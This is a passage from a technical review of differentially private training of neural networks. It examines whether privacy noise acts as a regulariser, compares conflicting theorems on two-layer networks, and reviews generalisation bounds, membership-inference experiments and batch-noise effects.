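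The comparison at the peak also favours DP-GD. Bombari and Mondelli chose DP-GD's clipping length and number of steps for the best validation performance, but ran ordinary gradient descent to convergence without regularisation. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak in models like this. A non-private run stopped at its best time would very likely do at least as well as DP-GD.

The theorem requires p to be at least of order n², so it doesn't show an improvement at the peak either. In that range, it bounds the absolute difference between the two losses, so private training can't be much worse or much better.

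### Bounds for networks that train their hidden weights

The random features model leaves out feature learning. Some recent theorems allow the hidden weights to move, but only a little. In a wide enough network, small changes spread over many weights can fit the training data, and the output remains nearly linear in those changes. Neural tangent kernel theory describes networks in this regime.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Non-convex Learning*, used this theory to bound the risk of DP-SGD in fully connected networks with several layers. Their version of the algorithm pulls the weights back whenever they move too far from their starting values. The bound has an approximation error, which measures how well a nearly linear network can fit the data at all. Leaving out logarithms and the factors for depth and input size, the other two terms are

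1/√T and m²√T/(n²ε²),

where m is the width. More steps reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal at T = n²ε²/m², when each is m/(nε). With n = 50,000, ε = 1 and a width of 1,000, that means 2,500 steps.

Width is a serious problem in this bound because the theory needs m to be large, but the privacy error increases with m. Many results of this kind require m to be larger than n, which would put m/(nε) above 1 at ε = 1. The bound may be loose, since Bombari and Mondelli's proof shows that the harm from noise need not grow with width. An earlier version, *Differentially Private Non-convex Learning for Multi-layer Neural Networks* (2023), also gives an explicit rule for a single ReLU unit. It compresses the inputs to k dimensions and sets T, up to a constant, to the smaller of n and n²ε²/(k·log(1/δ)).

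Two other papers analyse Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a one-dimensional curve for each connection instead of a single weight. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) covers full-batch DP-GD. Wang, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) add random batches, clipping and correlated noise in *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise*. With correlated noise, each step subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's noise, so some of the noise cancels over the run.

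Wang and colleagues study two-layer networks for binary classification. They train the first layer and freeze the second, the reverse of the random features model. Their main assumption is that there is one direction in which moving the weights would improve the prediction for every training example, by at least γ per unit moved. They also need the width m to be at least about 1/γ⁴, but small enough that privacy noise doesn't push the weights out of the region where the analysis holds.

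For full batches and independent noise, the main terms of their bound are, without constants and logarithms,

1/(γ²ηT) and ηT · md/(n²ε²).

They balance at a training time of ηT = nε/(γ√(md)), which is also about the longest run the upper limit on width allows. At the smallest permitted width, the error is then √d/(γ³nε). With n = 50,000, d = 3,000 and ε = 1, this is 0.001 if γ = 1, but 1.1 if γ = 0.1. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how easily the starting network can separate the two classes. For a fixed γ, the corresponding non-private bound is of order 1/n, so privacy multiplies the bound by about √d/ε, or 55 in this example.

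Correlated noise lowered the training loss in experiments on generated data and on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8. But the experiments kept the noise multiplier fixed as λ changed, even though the noise needed for a given privacy budget depends on λ. For full-batch training at equal privacy, Wang and colleagues prove that there is always a λ that gives a smaller bound than independent noise, but the gain can be tiny. By their formula, λ = 0.5 reduces one of the two noise terms by only 0.2% in a run of 400 steps, and it reduces the other only if the step size is below about 0.004.

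Under these bounds for trained hidden weights, training should run longer when there is more data or a larger privacy budget, because further training keeps reducing the first term. In the random features model, however, the stopping time of about d/p doesn't depend on ε and depends on n only logarithmically. Once the fast directions have converged, using a larger budget to reduce the noise in each step helps more than using it to take more steps.

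## Why theorems about nearly the same network disagree

Shi and colleagues and Ding and colleagues analysed almost the same network on the same kind of two-patch data, but their results conflict over the same range of signal strengths. With 1,000 training examples, q = 3, and data noise 15 times as long as the signal, Shi and colleagues' theorem implies that DP-GD can classify at least 99% of new examples correctly, whereas Ding and colleagues' theorem implies that private training memorises the data noise and learns almost none of the signal. Both theorems can be correct because they are proved for different activation functions, initial weights and amounts of privacy noise. The comparison also suggests a simpler explanation for the benefit of privacy noise, which is that it makes up for initial weights that are too small. If so, larger initial weights would probably work just as well.

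### The assumptions side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For Ding and colleagues, it lists the conditions of their memorisation theorem, which covers the disputed range.

| | Shi and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the activation function | Rises until the response reaches κ, then stays at 1 | Keeps rising with the response |
| Initial response to data noise | Below κ | Between ε^(−1/q) and 1 |
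| Step size | Lower and upper limits | Upper limit |
| Privacy noise in each step | Chosen to suit the signal, which then determines ε | Determined by ε |
| Accumulated privacy noise | Carries some filters past κ | Stays within the scale of the initial weights |
| Result for 1/SNR between n^(1/q) and √n | Learns the signal | Memorises data noise |

The two theorems assume very different initial weights. Under Ding and colleagues' conditions, the initial response to data noise is between about 0.6 and 1 at ε = 5 and q = 3, and a response of 2 counts as memorised in their theorem. In Shi and colleagues' network, the responses start below κ, which must be less than about 1/1,500 with 100 filters per group and this SNR.

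Ding and colleagues also rule out the benefit in advance by limiting the privacy noise. The longest run they allow is proportional to the size of the initial weights, so the accumulated noise can't outgrow those weights. In their proof for stronger signals, the noise can remove at most half of the best filter's initial response to the signal. The proof then counts the noise only as a loss, although a random walk is as likely to raise a response as to lower it. This is a sensible way to prove that a network can learn despite the noise, but it can't reveal a case where the noise helps.

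Mismatched step sizes are a problem within Shi and colleagues' own comparison. With a signal of length 1 and κ = 1/1,500, their theorem for ordinary gradient descent requires a step size below about 0.004, while their theorem for DP-GD requires about 100. The two ranges overlap only if κ is below about 4 millionths.

### Why more noise would not help both networks

The amount of privacy noise can't explain the whole disagreement. Training Ding and colleagues' network with more noise would probably not change the outcome, because of its activation function.

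Suppose random weights of typical size s give a filter its first responses, about s‖μ‖ to the signal and s‖ξ‖ to the data noise of one example. Each response stays small while the slope is tiny, and then takes off. The update formulas make the waiting times proportional to

1/(s^(q−2) · ‖μ‖^q) for the signal and n/(s^(q−2) · ‖ξ‖^q) for the data noise.

The size s cancels when we compare the two times. In the example above, the data noise starts growing rapidly in about 30% of the time the signal needs, whether the random weights are large or small, as long as the responses start well below 1. Privacy noise is equally strong in every direction, so it raises both responses in the same proportion without changing their order. In Shi and colleagues' network the order can change, because the slope stops rising at κ and the signal then grows faster than the data noise.

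This is an inference from the update formulas, but Ding and colleagues' simulation fits it. It used initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001, 500 training passes and a step size of 0.01. If the signal had length 1 and there were 100 training examples, the noise needed for ε = 1 at an SNR of 0.2 would add up to about 150 times the initial weights. With 1,000 examples, it would still be about 15 times. These runs therefore probably exceeded the theorem's limit on accumulated noise by a wide margin, yet memorisation still dominated.

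Ding and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise. Accuracy on clean test pictures fell as ε got smaller, especially when the noise in the training pictures was strong. If privacy noise generally helped with weak signals, the pattern should have been the opposite. But this network differs from the two-layer ones in many ways, so the result is only weak evidence about the particular mechanism.

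### Privacy noise as a larger set of initial weights

Shi and colleagues' proof that ordinary gradient descent fails applies only when training starts from extremely small weights. For q = 3, the initial response to the signal must be below about κ²/(m²n). With 100 filters per group, 1,000 examples and κ = 1/1,500, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, less than a ten-billionth of κ. They explain that this limit keeps the learned signal small throughout training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover training that starts from larger weights.

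DP-GD in effect gets larger weights after its first step. The initial weights are Gaussian draws, the privacy noise is another Gaussian draw, and the gradient is negligible while every filter is in the slow region. The sum of two independent Gaussian draws is a Gaussian draw with a larger variance. After one step, DP-GD is therefore in almost the same position as ordinary gradient descent that started with a standard deviation of

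√(σ₀² + η²σ_b²)

instead of σ₀. Under the conditions of Theorem 3, the noise in a single step is enough to change a typical filter's response to the signal by about κ or more.

The paper's own bound on test error treats the two sources of randomness alike. The bound gets worse as the following sum grows relative to the learned signal:

σ₀σ_p√d + ησ_bσ_p√(dT) + terms that involve neither.

The first term comes from the initial weights and the second from T steps of privacy noise. Initial weights as large as the accumulated noise would worsen the bound as much as the noise does, but they could also move filters past κ. Their standard deviation would need to be above about κ/‖μ‖ to get filters out of the slow region, and below about SNR/(m‖μ‖) to avoid overwhelming the signal. Both conditions can be met whenever κ is below SNR/m, which Shi and colleagues already assume.

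Adding noise in only the first few steps should work too. Once a filter is past κ, further noise doesn't help in the proof, and it increases the second term above. A non-private run with noise only in the early steps should therefore do at least as well as DP-GD, which has to keep adding noise for privacy.

If these inferences are right, calling the benefit "regularisation" is misleading. The noise would be correcting a poor choice of initial weights for this activation function, and someone training without privacy could choose better ones.

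### What the theory of ordinary ReLU networks adds

An ordinary ReLU has no slow region, so it shows what gradient descent can do on this data when nothing holds the filters back. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed such a network without any privacy noise. They allowed a small share p of wrong labels and proved that gradient descent reaches a near-zero training loss with a test error of at most

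p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d)),

where C₂ is a constant, provided that n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) is large enough. When this quantity is too small, the test error is at least p + 0.1. The network memorises data noise in both cases, but in the first case this does little harm.

Kou and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to Shi and colleagues' task, because it requires 1/SNR to be above about √n, while Shi and colleagues need it to be below √n. With 1,000 examples and patches of a million numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Kou and colleagues cover values of 1/SNR from about 32 upwards and prove good accuracy up to about 180. Shi and colleagues prove a benefit from privacy noise when 1/SNR is between 10 and 32.

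So gradient descent provably succeeds with a ReLU when the signal is weaker than in the disputed range. It probably also succeeds with a stronger signal, but that is an inference. Extending the result to a Huberized ReLU whose filters start beyond κ is also an inference. The two functions have the same slope beyond κ, but other filters may still start in the slow region.

A simple calculation also shows that the task in Shi and colleagues' simulation isn't hard without privacy. Add the two patches of each training input, multiply the result by the label, and average over all 1,000 examples. Then classify a new input by the sign of its inner product with this average, again after adding its patches. At the highest level of data noise, the signal contributes 1 to the inner product, and the data noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of

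σ_p² · √(d/n) = 0.35.

This rule would be correct about 99.8% of the time, compared with 95% for DP-GD and 75% for ordinary gradient descent in the simulation. It suits this data unusually well because both patches add up. But the data contained enough information to do much better than 75%, so that figure reflects how the network was trained.

### How private the simulation was

We can calculate the ε missing from Shi and colleagues' simulation using its settings and their Lemma 6. With the lemma's free parameter λ at its best value, ε is again R + 2√(R · ln(2/δ)), and after T steps

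R = T · (2‖μ‖² + 3σ_p²d)/(σ_b²n²m).

The paper's description of the runs doesn't give the number of steps either, so the table uses 100 and 1,000, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The values of ε are not in the paper.

| Data noise σ_p | Accuracy gained with DP-GD | ε after 100 steps | ε after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 6 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 5 points | 22 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 42 | 236 |

The privacy guarantee is weakest where the gain in accuracy is largest. Longer noise vectors in the data make the task harder for ordinary gradient descent, and they also let each example contribute more to the gradient. The privacy noise stayed at the same level, so it hid these larger contributions less well.

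The true number of steps was probably higher than 1,000. Under the paper's update rule, each step adds at most about 0.0005 to a filter's response to the signal, because η‖μ‖²/m is 0.001 and only about half of the examples activate a given filter through the signal. The test loss of DP-GD at σ_p = 0.5 was below 0.2, which requires an average response of about 1.5. Reaching that response would take at least 3,000 steps, and ε would be about 600.

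Lemma 6 gives an upper limit on the privacy loss, so the actual loss may be smaller. The lemma doesn't account for the two patches being perpendicular, but it also counts only one of the two examples in a swap. Correcting both lowers the figure from 42 to about 31. It would fall further if we could assume that gradients shrink as the network fits its examples, but a formal guarantee has to allow for an example that the network gets wrong.

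The simulation is outside the conditions of Theorem 3, so these figures don't contradict it. Lemma 6 requires only a dimension well above the logarithm of n/δ, and 2,000 should be enough. Using the much smaller privacy noise in Theorem 3, with its constant set to 1, would raise ε to about 77,000 after 100 steps. Reaching ε = 8 at the highest level of data noise would require about 4 times the simulation's privacy noise for 100 steps, and 12 times for 1,000. Shi and colleagues don't report how accurate DP-GD is with that much privacy noise, so the simulation doesn't show a gain in accuracy at a useful level of privacy.

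### Guarantees that hold only for typical data

Neither analysis includes gradient clipping, so both privacy guarantees depend on the data being typical. Ding and colleagues explicitly call theirs a "distributional" guarantee, meaning that for data drawn from their model, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-private with high probability over the draw. Shi and colleagues instead add the probability of an unusually long data-noise vector to δ, which makes the result look like a standard guarantee.

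People with unusual data lose the most protection. Suppose Lemma 6 gives ε = 1 for data noise of typical length. For someone whose data-noise vector is ten times as long, R is about 100 times as large and ε is about 12. The effect could be worse in Ding and colleagues' network because the slope of its activation function has no upper limit. A longer vector can produce a larger response and therefore a steeper slope, which increases the gradient further.

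Clipping would fix this with little effect on training on the simulated data. With 2,000 numbers per patch, the length of the data noise typically varies by less than 2% between examples. If the clipping length in Shi and colleagues' network were set slightly above the largest gradient expected from typical data, clipping would almost never shorten a gradient, and the guarantee would hold for any dataset.

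### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Neither paper describes a run that varies the initial weights. The decisive experiment would do so on Shi and colleagues' data, with clipping, a stated κ and privacy noise set for a chosen ε. Each method would get its own best step size and stopping time. The two explanations predict different results:

| Run | If the noise only carries filters past κ | If the noise helps in some other way |
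|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GD, small initial weights | Poor | Poor |
| DP-GD, small initial weights | Good | Good |
| Ordinary GD, larger initial weights | At least as good as DP-GD | Worse than DP-GD |
| Ordinary GD, noise in the first few steps only | At least as good as DP-GD | Worse than DP-GD |
| DP-GD, larger initial weights | No better than ordinary GD from the same weights | Better than ordinary GD from the same weights |

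The larger weights needn't be unusual. In the published simulation, the privacy noise accumulated over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.032 per weight. A common default for ReLU networks draws the initial weights with a standard deviation of √(2/d), which is also about 0.032 when each patch has d = 2,000 numbers.

Recording the filters' responses would show whether and when they cross κ. Repeating the runs with Ding and colleagues' activation function would test the other half of the explanation. In that network, neither larger initial weights nor more privacy noise should help the signal overtake the data noise.

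## Does a smaller generalisation gap mean a better model?

The theorems about two-layer networks hold only for particular data, starting weights and activation functions. A more general theorem covers any differentially private algorithm on any data distribution, but it limits the generalisation gap, not the test error. A model can have a small gap because it does badly on its training data. Poor training performance explains most of the small gap in two experiments presented as evidence that privacy noise acts as a regulariser.

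### Why privacy limits the gap

Suppose a network trains on n photographs, and the loss on each one is between 0 and 1. Now swap one of them, a picture of a red car, for a fresh photograph and train a second network from scratch. The red car is new to the second network, so the second network's average loss on it is the test loss. The first network's average loss on it is the training loss. The two training sets differ in only one example, so differential privacy keeps these averages close:

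test loss ≤ e^ε · training loss + δ.

Since the test loss is at most 1, the gap is at most

1 − e^(−ε) + e^(−ε) · δ.

*Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Differentially Private Learning Algorithms* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) proves a bound of this form. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so it applies equally to very large networks. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) credits the underlying observation to Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy.

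For Gaussian noise, we can calculate a tighter limit from the full privacy curve. The average gap can't exceed the largest change that swapping one example makes to the probability of any outcome. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the limits are:

| ε | Limit from the (ε, δ) pair alone | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 63 points | 11 points |
| 8 | 99.97 points | 60 points |

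At ε = 8, a network with 3% training error and 40% test error would be within the limit for Gaussian noise. The theorem therefore allows severe overfitting at the budgets that people often use for image classifiers. Private networks usually have much smaller gaps than this, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Guarantees for a single run

These limits apply to the average gap, and the gap in a single run could be much larger. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved a limit that holds with high probability. They were concerned with scientists who choose each analysis after seeing earlier results from the same data, which can make chance patterns look real. Gradient descent reuses data in a similar way, because each step depends on the results of earlier steps.

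Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved a bound with a much milder requirement on δ. Jung and colleagues then found a simpler proof with better constants, and He and colleagues reduced the constant in a related bound from 13 to 9. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the results are:

| Source | Limit on the gap | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
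| *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* | 4ε | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Bassily and colleagues | 18ε | No guarantee | 18 points |
| Jung and colleagues | About e^ε − 1 | 11 points | 1.1 points |
| He and colleagues | 9ε | 90 points | 9 points |

The bound of 4ε can fail with probability up to 8δ^ε, which is greater than 1 in both columns. For 95% confidence at ε = 0.1, δ would have to be about 10⁻²². The figures for Jung and colleagues are 95% confidence limits on the difference between the test error and a privately reported training error. Any inaccuracy in that report adds to the limit.

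In their proof, Jung and colleagues imagine replacing the dataset after training with a random draw from all the datasets that could have led to the same model, weighted by how likely each one is. This doesn't change the joint distribution of datasets and models, so a reported training error that was accurate for the original data must usually be accurate for the replacement too. Because training was private, seeing the model hardly changes what we should expect a typical training example to look like. The replacement data therefore resemble new data on average, so the reported error must be close to the test error.

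He et al. call their improvements significant in practice because ε can be as large as 10 in deep learning, but at ε = 10 their high-probability bound on the generalisation gap is 90, and the older bound is 130. Neither is informative, because the loss can't exceed 1.

Combining the privacy costs of separate steps also gives bounds on the generalisation gap for iterative training. If the noise per step is fixed, a longer run has a larger ε and a looser bound. If the trainer fixes the privacy budget in advance, the bound is the same for a run of any length, so it gives no reason to prefer a short run.

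### Smaller gaps without lower test error

The theorems that bound a private algorithm's generalisation gap hold for bad models as well as good ones, including a model that ignores its data. Bassily and colleagues proved that a private algorithm's error on new data stays close to its error on the sample, whether or not that error is low.

Khatri's experiments show how this works in a neural network. He generated records with 200 binary attributes, of which 100 were random and 100 depended weakly on the label, and deliberately chose a network that would overfit them. He divided the records into ten parts, trained on each part in turn for 150 epochs (passes over the data), and measured the error on all ten parts together. That understates the error on new examples, because one of the ten parts was the training set. Removing it and averaging over the ten runs gives:

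| Noise multiplier | Training error | Error on new examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0% | 41% | 41 points |
| 2 | 31% | 43% | 12 points |
| 4 | 32% | 43% | 11 points |
| 8 | 33% | 44% | 11 points |
| 40 | 45% | 48% | 3 points |

The generalisation gap shrank under privacy noise only because the training error rose. The private networks did slightly worse on new examples than the non-private one at every noise level, though Khatri's description of their test errors as similar is fair for the smaller amounts of noise. At a noise multiplier of 40, the gap almost disappeared because the network was close to guessing.

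The large gap without privacy also seems to have done little harm. In a separate run, ordinary SGD reached 100% training accuracy within a few epochs, while its test accuracy stayed at about 60%, with no visible decline for a regulariser to prevent. Khatri saw signs of slightly better test accuracy with privacy in one plot, at a noise multiplier of 4. However, that plot used only 1,000 test examples, so chance could easily produce a difference of one or two points, and the ten-run averages at the same noise multiplier show lower test accuracy with privacy.

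Khatri lists early stopping, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight penalties as standard defences against overfitting, but doesn't compare DP-SGD with any of them. He doesn't give ε for these runs. The training errors are all multiples of 0.001, which suggests 1,000 training examples per run, although he describes a dataset of a million records. If so, each batch of 960 contained nearly all the training data, and the accounting formula for full-batch training gives an ε of roughly 48 at a noise multiplier of 2 and roughly 9 at a multiplier of 8.

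### What the language model experiment measured

In *LLM-CEG*, Kato Mivule fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights, on synthetic patient records, and credited DP with the private models' lower perplexity on general text. A test of generalisation would use new patient records instead. We can estimate the loss on those by adding the reported gap to the final training loss:

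| Model | Final training loss | Gap | Estimated loss on new records | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 180 |
| ε = 8 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 1.07 | 120 |
| ε = 2 | 2.79 | 0.03 | 2.82 | 121 |
| ε = 0.5 | 6.08 | 0.03 | 6.12 | 122 |

These estimates are rough, because Mivule may have measured the training loss and the gap in slightly different ways, but the differences between models are large. The non-private model had the widest gap and, by this estimate, the lowest loss on new records. The model with ε = 0.5 had one of the smallest gaps but had barely learned what a patient record looks like.

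The perplexity on general text probably measures how little each model changed. It was almost the same for all three private models, even though their training losses ranged from 1 to 6. The simplest explanation is that DistilGPT-2 already scored about 120 on these sentences, and private fine-tuning left that ability mostly intact. Mivule doesn't report the model's perplexity before fine-tuning, which would show whether this is right. If it was about 120, the model would have done just as well on these sentences without fine-tuning, and the private models' scores would not be evidence of regularisation.

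The non-private baseline also trained for all ten epochs, with no early stopping and no reported tuning. Its average training loss in the first epoch was 1.00, about the same as the ε = 8 model's in the tenth. A non-private model stopped after one epoch would therefore be a much better comparison. The missing error peak in Bombari and Mondelli's simulations raises the same problem.

### Noise against early stopping on real images

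In *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021) asked which method best combined accuracy with resistance to membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given example was in the training data. They compared models after every epoch, so they could stop each method at its best point. In their main attack, the attacker guesses "yes" when the model's loss on the example is below a threshold, because models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on.

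They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for 15 epochs on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They repeated each experiment ten times. All the DP-SGD runs used the same clipping length, with noise multipliers from 0 to 0.05. At any given epoch, more noise made the attack less successful but also lowered accuracy. For almost every noisy model, a noiseless model from some epoch was at least as accurate and at least as hard to attack.

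This is good evidence against the idea that noise generally improves test accuracy, because the runs differed only in their noise and Liu and colleagues compared them at the same epochs. They also clipped gradients in the noiseless runs, so clipping can't explain the loss of accuracy.

The CIFAR-100 runs are much less useful as a test of privacy. Even the noisiest run had an ε of about 7,000, and the run with a noise multiplier of 0.01 had an ε of about 186,000. Values this large provide no meaningful formal protection, so the runs compare early stopping with only a token amount of noise.

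Liu and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, a meaningful privacy budget. DP-SGD reached about 86% accuracy, and the attack did no better than guessing. A non-private method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, gave a better combination of accuracy and resistance to the attack. Since the attack on DP-SGD was already close to guessing, SAM's advantage must have been mainly in accuracy.

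The stopping time also changed how the ordinary regularisers ranked on CIFAR-100. After the last epoch, SAM leaked the most information and dropout the least. When Liu and colleagues considered every epoch, SAM had the best trade-off. A comparison at one arbitrary stopping time, like the one in *LLM-CEG*, can therefore rank the methods wrongly.

*Differential Privacy Regularization* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2024) cites similar findings about ordinary regularisation. In experiments by Lomurno and Matteucci, dropout and ridge-type penalties protected against attacks about as well as DP-SGD, with much less loss of accuracy.

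### What attacks on the average example miss

An attack's average success can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attacker can identify 100 of 25,000 patients with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Averaged over members and non-members, the attacker is wrong 49.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most experiments this would look like complete protection. The exposed people are often those with unusual data, which the network has to memorise.

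Liu and colleagues treated an example as exposed if the attack classified it correctly in all ten runs. They found more exposed training examples with DP-SGD than with SAM, and concluded that DP-SGD leaves some people particularly vulnerable. But their measure doesn't identify vulnerable people, because an easy picture has a low loss whether or not the network trained on it. The attack therefore classifies it as a training example every time, and it counts as exposed if it is one. The shares they plot start at about 40% of all examples, far too many to be outliers. A better test compares the loss on the same example in models that did and didn't train on it.

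Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, tested networks of different widths on image classification, translation and predicting shopping patterns. Their membership inference attack used other trained models to set a separate threshold for each example. The attack's success could keep rising with more epochs even after test error had levelled off, because loss was still falling faster on training examples than on new ones. Stopping when validation error is lowest may therefore be too late for privacy.

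When each network stopped at its lowest validation error, wider networks were more accurate but easier to attack. When Tan and colleagues instead stopped each network at the same level of attack success, the wider ones still had lower test error. They found a similar pattern in a preliminary experiment with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, which fits Bombari and Mondelli's finding that greater width doesn't necessarily make private training worse. Even so, Tan and colleagues don't recommend early stopping as the only protection.

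Early stopping gives no formal privacy guarantee, no matter when training stops. After one full-batch step without noise, an attacker who knows the starting weights and every example except one can work out exactly how the remaining example changed the step. The attacker can then check whether a particular patient's scan would have produced that change. More realistic attackers know much less, but early stopping does not limit what a better attack could achieve.

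Two well-known studies support this objection. For *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues planted invented secrets in the training text of language models. The models memorised the secrets early in training, before they began to overfit, so stopping at the usual point wouldn't have prevented the memorisation, but differentially private training did. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni and colleagues, 2024) measured how much five defences without formal guarantees leaked about the most vulnerable examples. None was competitive with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, even though that version added too little noise for a meaningful ε.

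Aerni and colleagues' result looks like the opposite of Liu and colleagues', although both involve DP-SGD with a very large ε. The most likely reason is that they measured different things. A method that improves accuracy and narrows the average generalisation gap can resist attacks on typical examples well, but DP-SGD's clipping and noise limit the influence of every example, including the most unusual.

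More recent experiments on language models have often used average measures too. In *LLM-CEG*, the attack correctly classified 85.8% of the 500 records for the non-private model and about 60% for each private model. Because 300 of the records were training examples, an attacker who labelled every record a training example would also be right 60% of the time. The private models therefore resisted this attack almost completely, with the same result at ε = 0.5 and ε = 8, although Mivule counts the 60% as a 10-point advantage over guessing. Mivule also cites a 2025 study by Higashi and Nakai, who found that changing ε had little effect on their attack results. Attacks that give similar results under strong and moderate guarantees provide little information about the people most at risk.

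### Whether noise acts as a penalty on the weights

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal offer a mathematical reason to doubt that privacy noise regularises at all. They consider a single linear neuron, whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs x, and take one gradient step with squared-error loss. If the noise in each gradient coordinate has standard deviation σ_b and the step size is η, the expected loss after the step is

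(loss after the same step without noise) + η²σ_b² · (sum of the squared inputs).

The extra term depends only on the inputs, so its gradient with respect to the weights is zero. Unlike a ridge penalty, it doesn't favour one set of weights over another. This agrees with the earlier result for linear regression.

Ordinary gradient descent and DP-SGD match only in the average direction of a step, although Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal conclude that they are exactly the same optimisation algorithm. The noise in DP-SGD makes the final weights vary from run to run, and this variation both protects privacy and adds to the test error.

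One paper proposes replacing the noise with a penalty proportional to the sum, over all weights, of the squared weight times its squared input, the term it derives for noise proportional to each weight. It predicts that this will protect training data better than DP-SGD, but reports no experiments. The penalty might reduce overfitting, and so make attacks less successful on average. But it adds no randomness, so it can't provide a differential privacy guarantee by itself.

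The derivation also leaves out clipping, which does change what the neuron learns. If the input has length 1 and the clipping length is 1, the clipped gradient stops growing once the prediction error exceeds 0.5. Training then works as if the loss were quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This makes the neuron less sensitive to wrong labels and outliers, so clipping can act as a regulariser even where the noise doesn't.

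In a network with nonlinear activation functions, the noise term can depend on the weights as well. For small steps, the extra loss is approximately

½ · η²σ_b² · (sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight).

These second derivatives measure how sharply the loss curves. For a linear neuron with squared error, they are the same at every set of weights, so the extra term does not affect the solution. With logistic loss, they vary with the weights even for a single neuron. For an input of 1 and a label of +1, the second derivative is 0.25 when the weight is 0 and about 0.045 when it is 3. The noise therefore adds less to the loss where the curve is flatter, and in a network it could in principle favour some solutions over others.

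## Does privacy noise favour better solutions, as small-batch noise does?

The random choice of examples in each SGD step adds an error to the gradient, called batch noise. Many researchers believe this noise is helpful, perhaps by steering the network towards solutions that generalise better. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, found that small batches keep their advantage under strong Gaussian noise, and that in one simple model the Gaussian noise strengthens it. But they did not show that privacy noise raises the test accuracy of deep networks.

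### Why small batches often generalise better

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) studied why networks trained with large batches tend to do worse on new data than those trained with batches of roughly 32 to 512 examples. It found that large batches tended to lead to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, while small batches tended to lead to flat ones. The usual explanation is that batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima. Flat minima should generalise better because the test loss is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift changes the loss less where it is flat.

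Both the finding and the explanation are disputed. With the same number of passes over the data, a large-batch run takes fewer steps, so *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposes training for longer. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites experiments in which adjusting the number of steps removed the generalisation gap completely, but *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites others in which the gap persisted however long training ran. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) also points out that sharp minima don't always generalise badly.

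The advantage of small batches also seems to depend on reusing data. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained two image classifiers and a small language model. Small batches led to better solutions when training made several passes over the data, but not when the model saw each example only once.

### How batch noise differs from privacy noise

Batch noise depends on the data and the current weights. It is a combination of the gradients of individual training examples, so with n examples it can point in at most n independent directions. A network with 25 million weights trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images has batch noise in at most about 5% of the available dimensions. Batch noise also fades as the network fits its data, and it reaches zero if the network fits every example exactly, because every gradient is then zero.

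Unlike small-batch noise, privacy noise is equally strong in every direction and stays at full strength even when the network fits the data perfectly. If the benefit of small-batch noise comes from its particular shape, privacy noise might overwhelm that benefit.

### Small batches under strong Gaussian noise

In *TAN Without a Burn*, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) had already found signs that privacy noise doesn't favour better solutions as small-batch noise does. They trained image classifiers with DP-SGD at different batch sizes B, keeping the number of steps and the ratio σ/B fixed so that the privacy noise in the averaged gradient stayed the same and only the batch noise varied. Test accuracy on ImageNet fell by about the same amount each time the batch size doubled, but on CIFAR-10 it hardly changed.

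Only the large-batch runs were private. The table compares the smallest and largest batch sizes in the ImageNet experiment. The number of passes and the ε for the small batch are calculated from the settings.

| | Batch of 128 | Batch of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| σ/B | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Passes over the data in 72,000 steps | 7 | 922 |
| ε | Over 9,000 | 8 |
| Test accuracy | Higher | 36.1% with the best settings |

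In their 2024 paper, Sander and colleagues tested whether clipping caused the advantage of small batches. They trained the same kind of network, with 25 million weights, for 72,000 steps without clipping, and set σ/B to 0.0006, four times its value in the private runs. The noise added at each step had a length of about 3, which was greater than the gradient's length throughout training. Small batches still did better than large ones, so clipping can't be the only cause.

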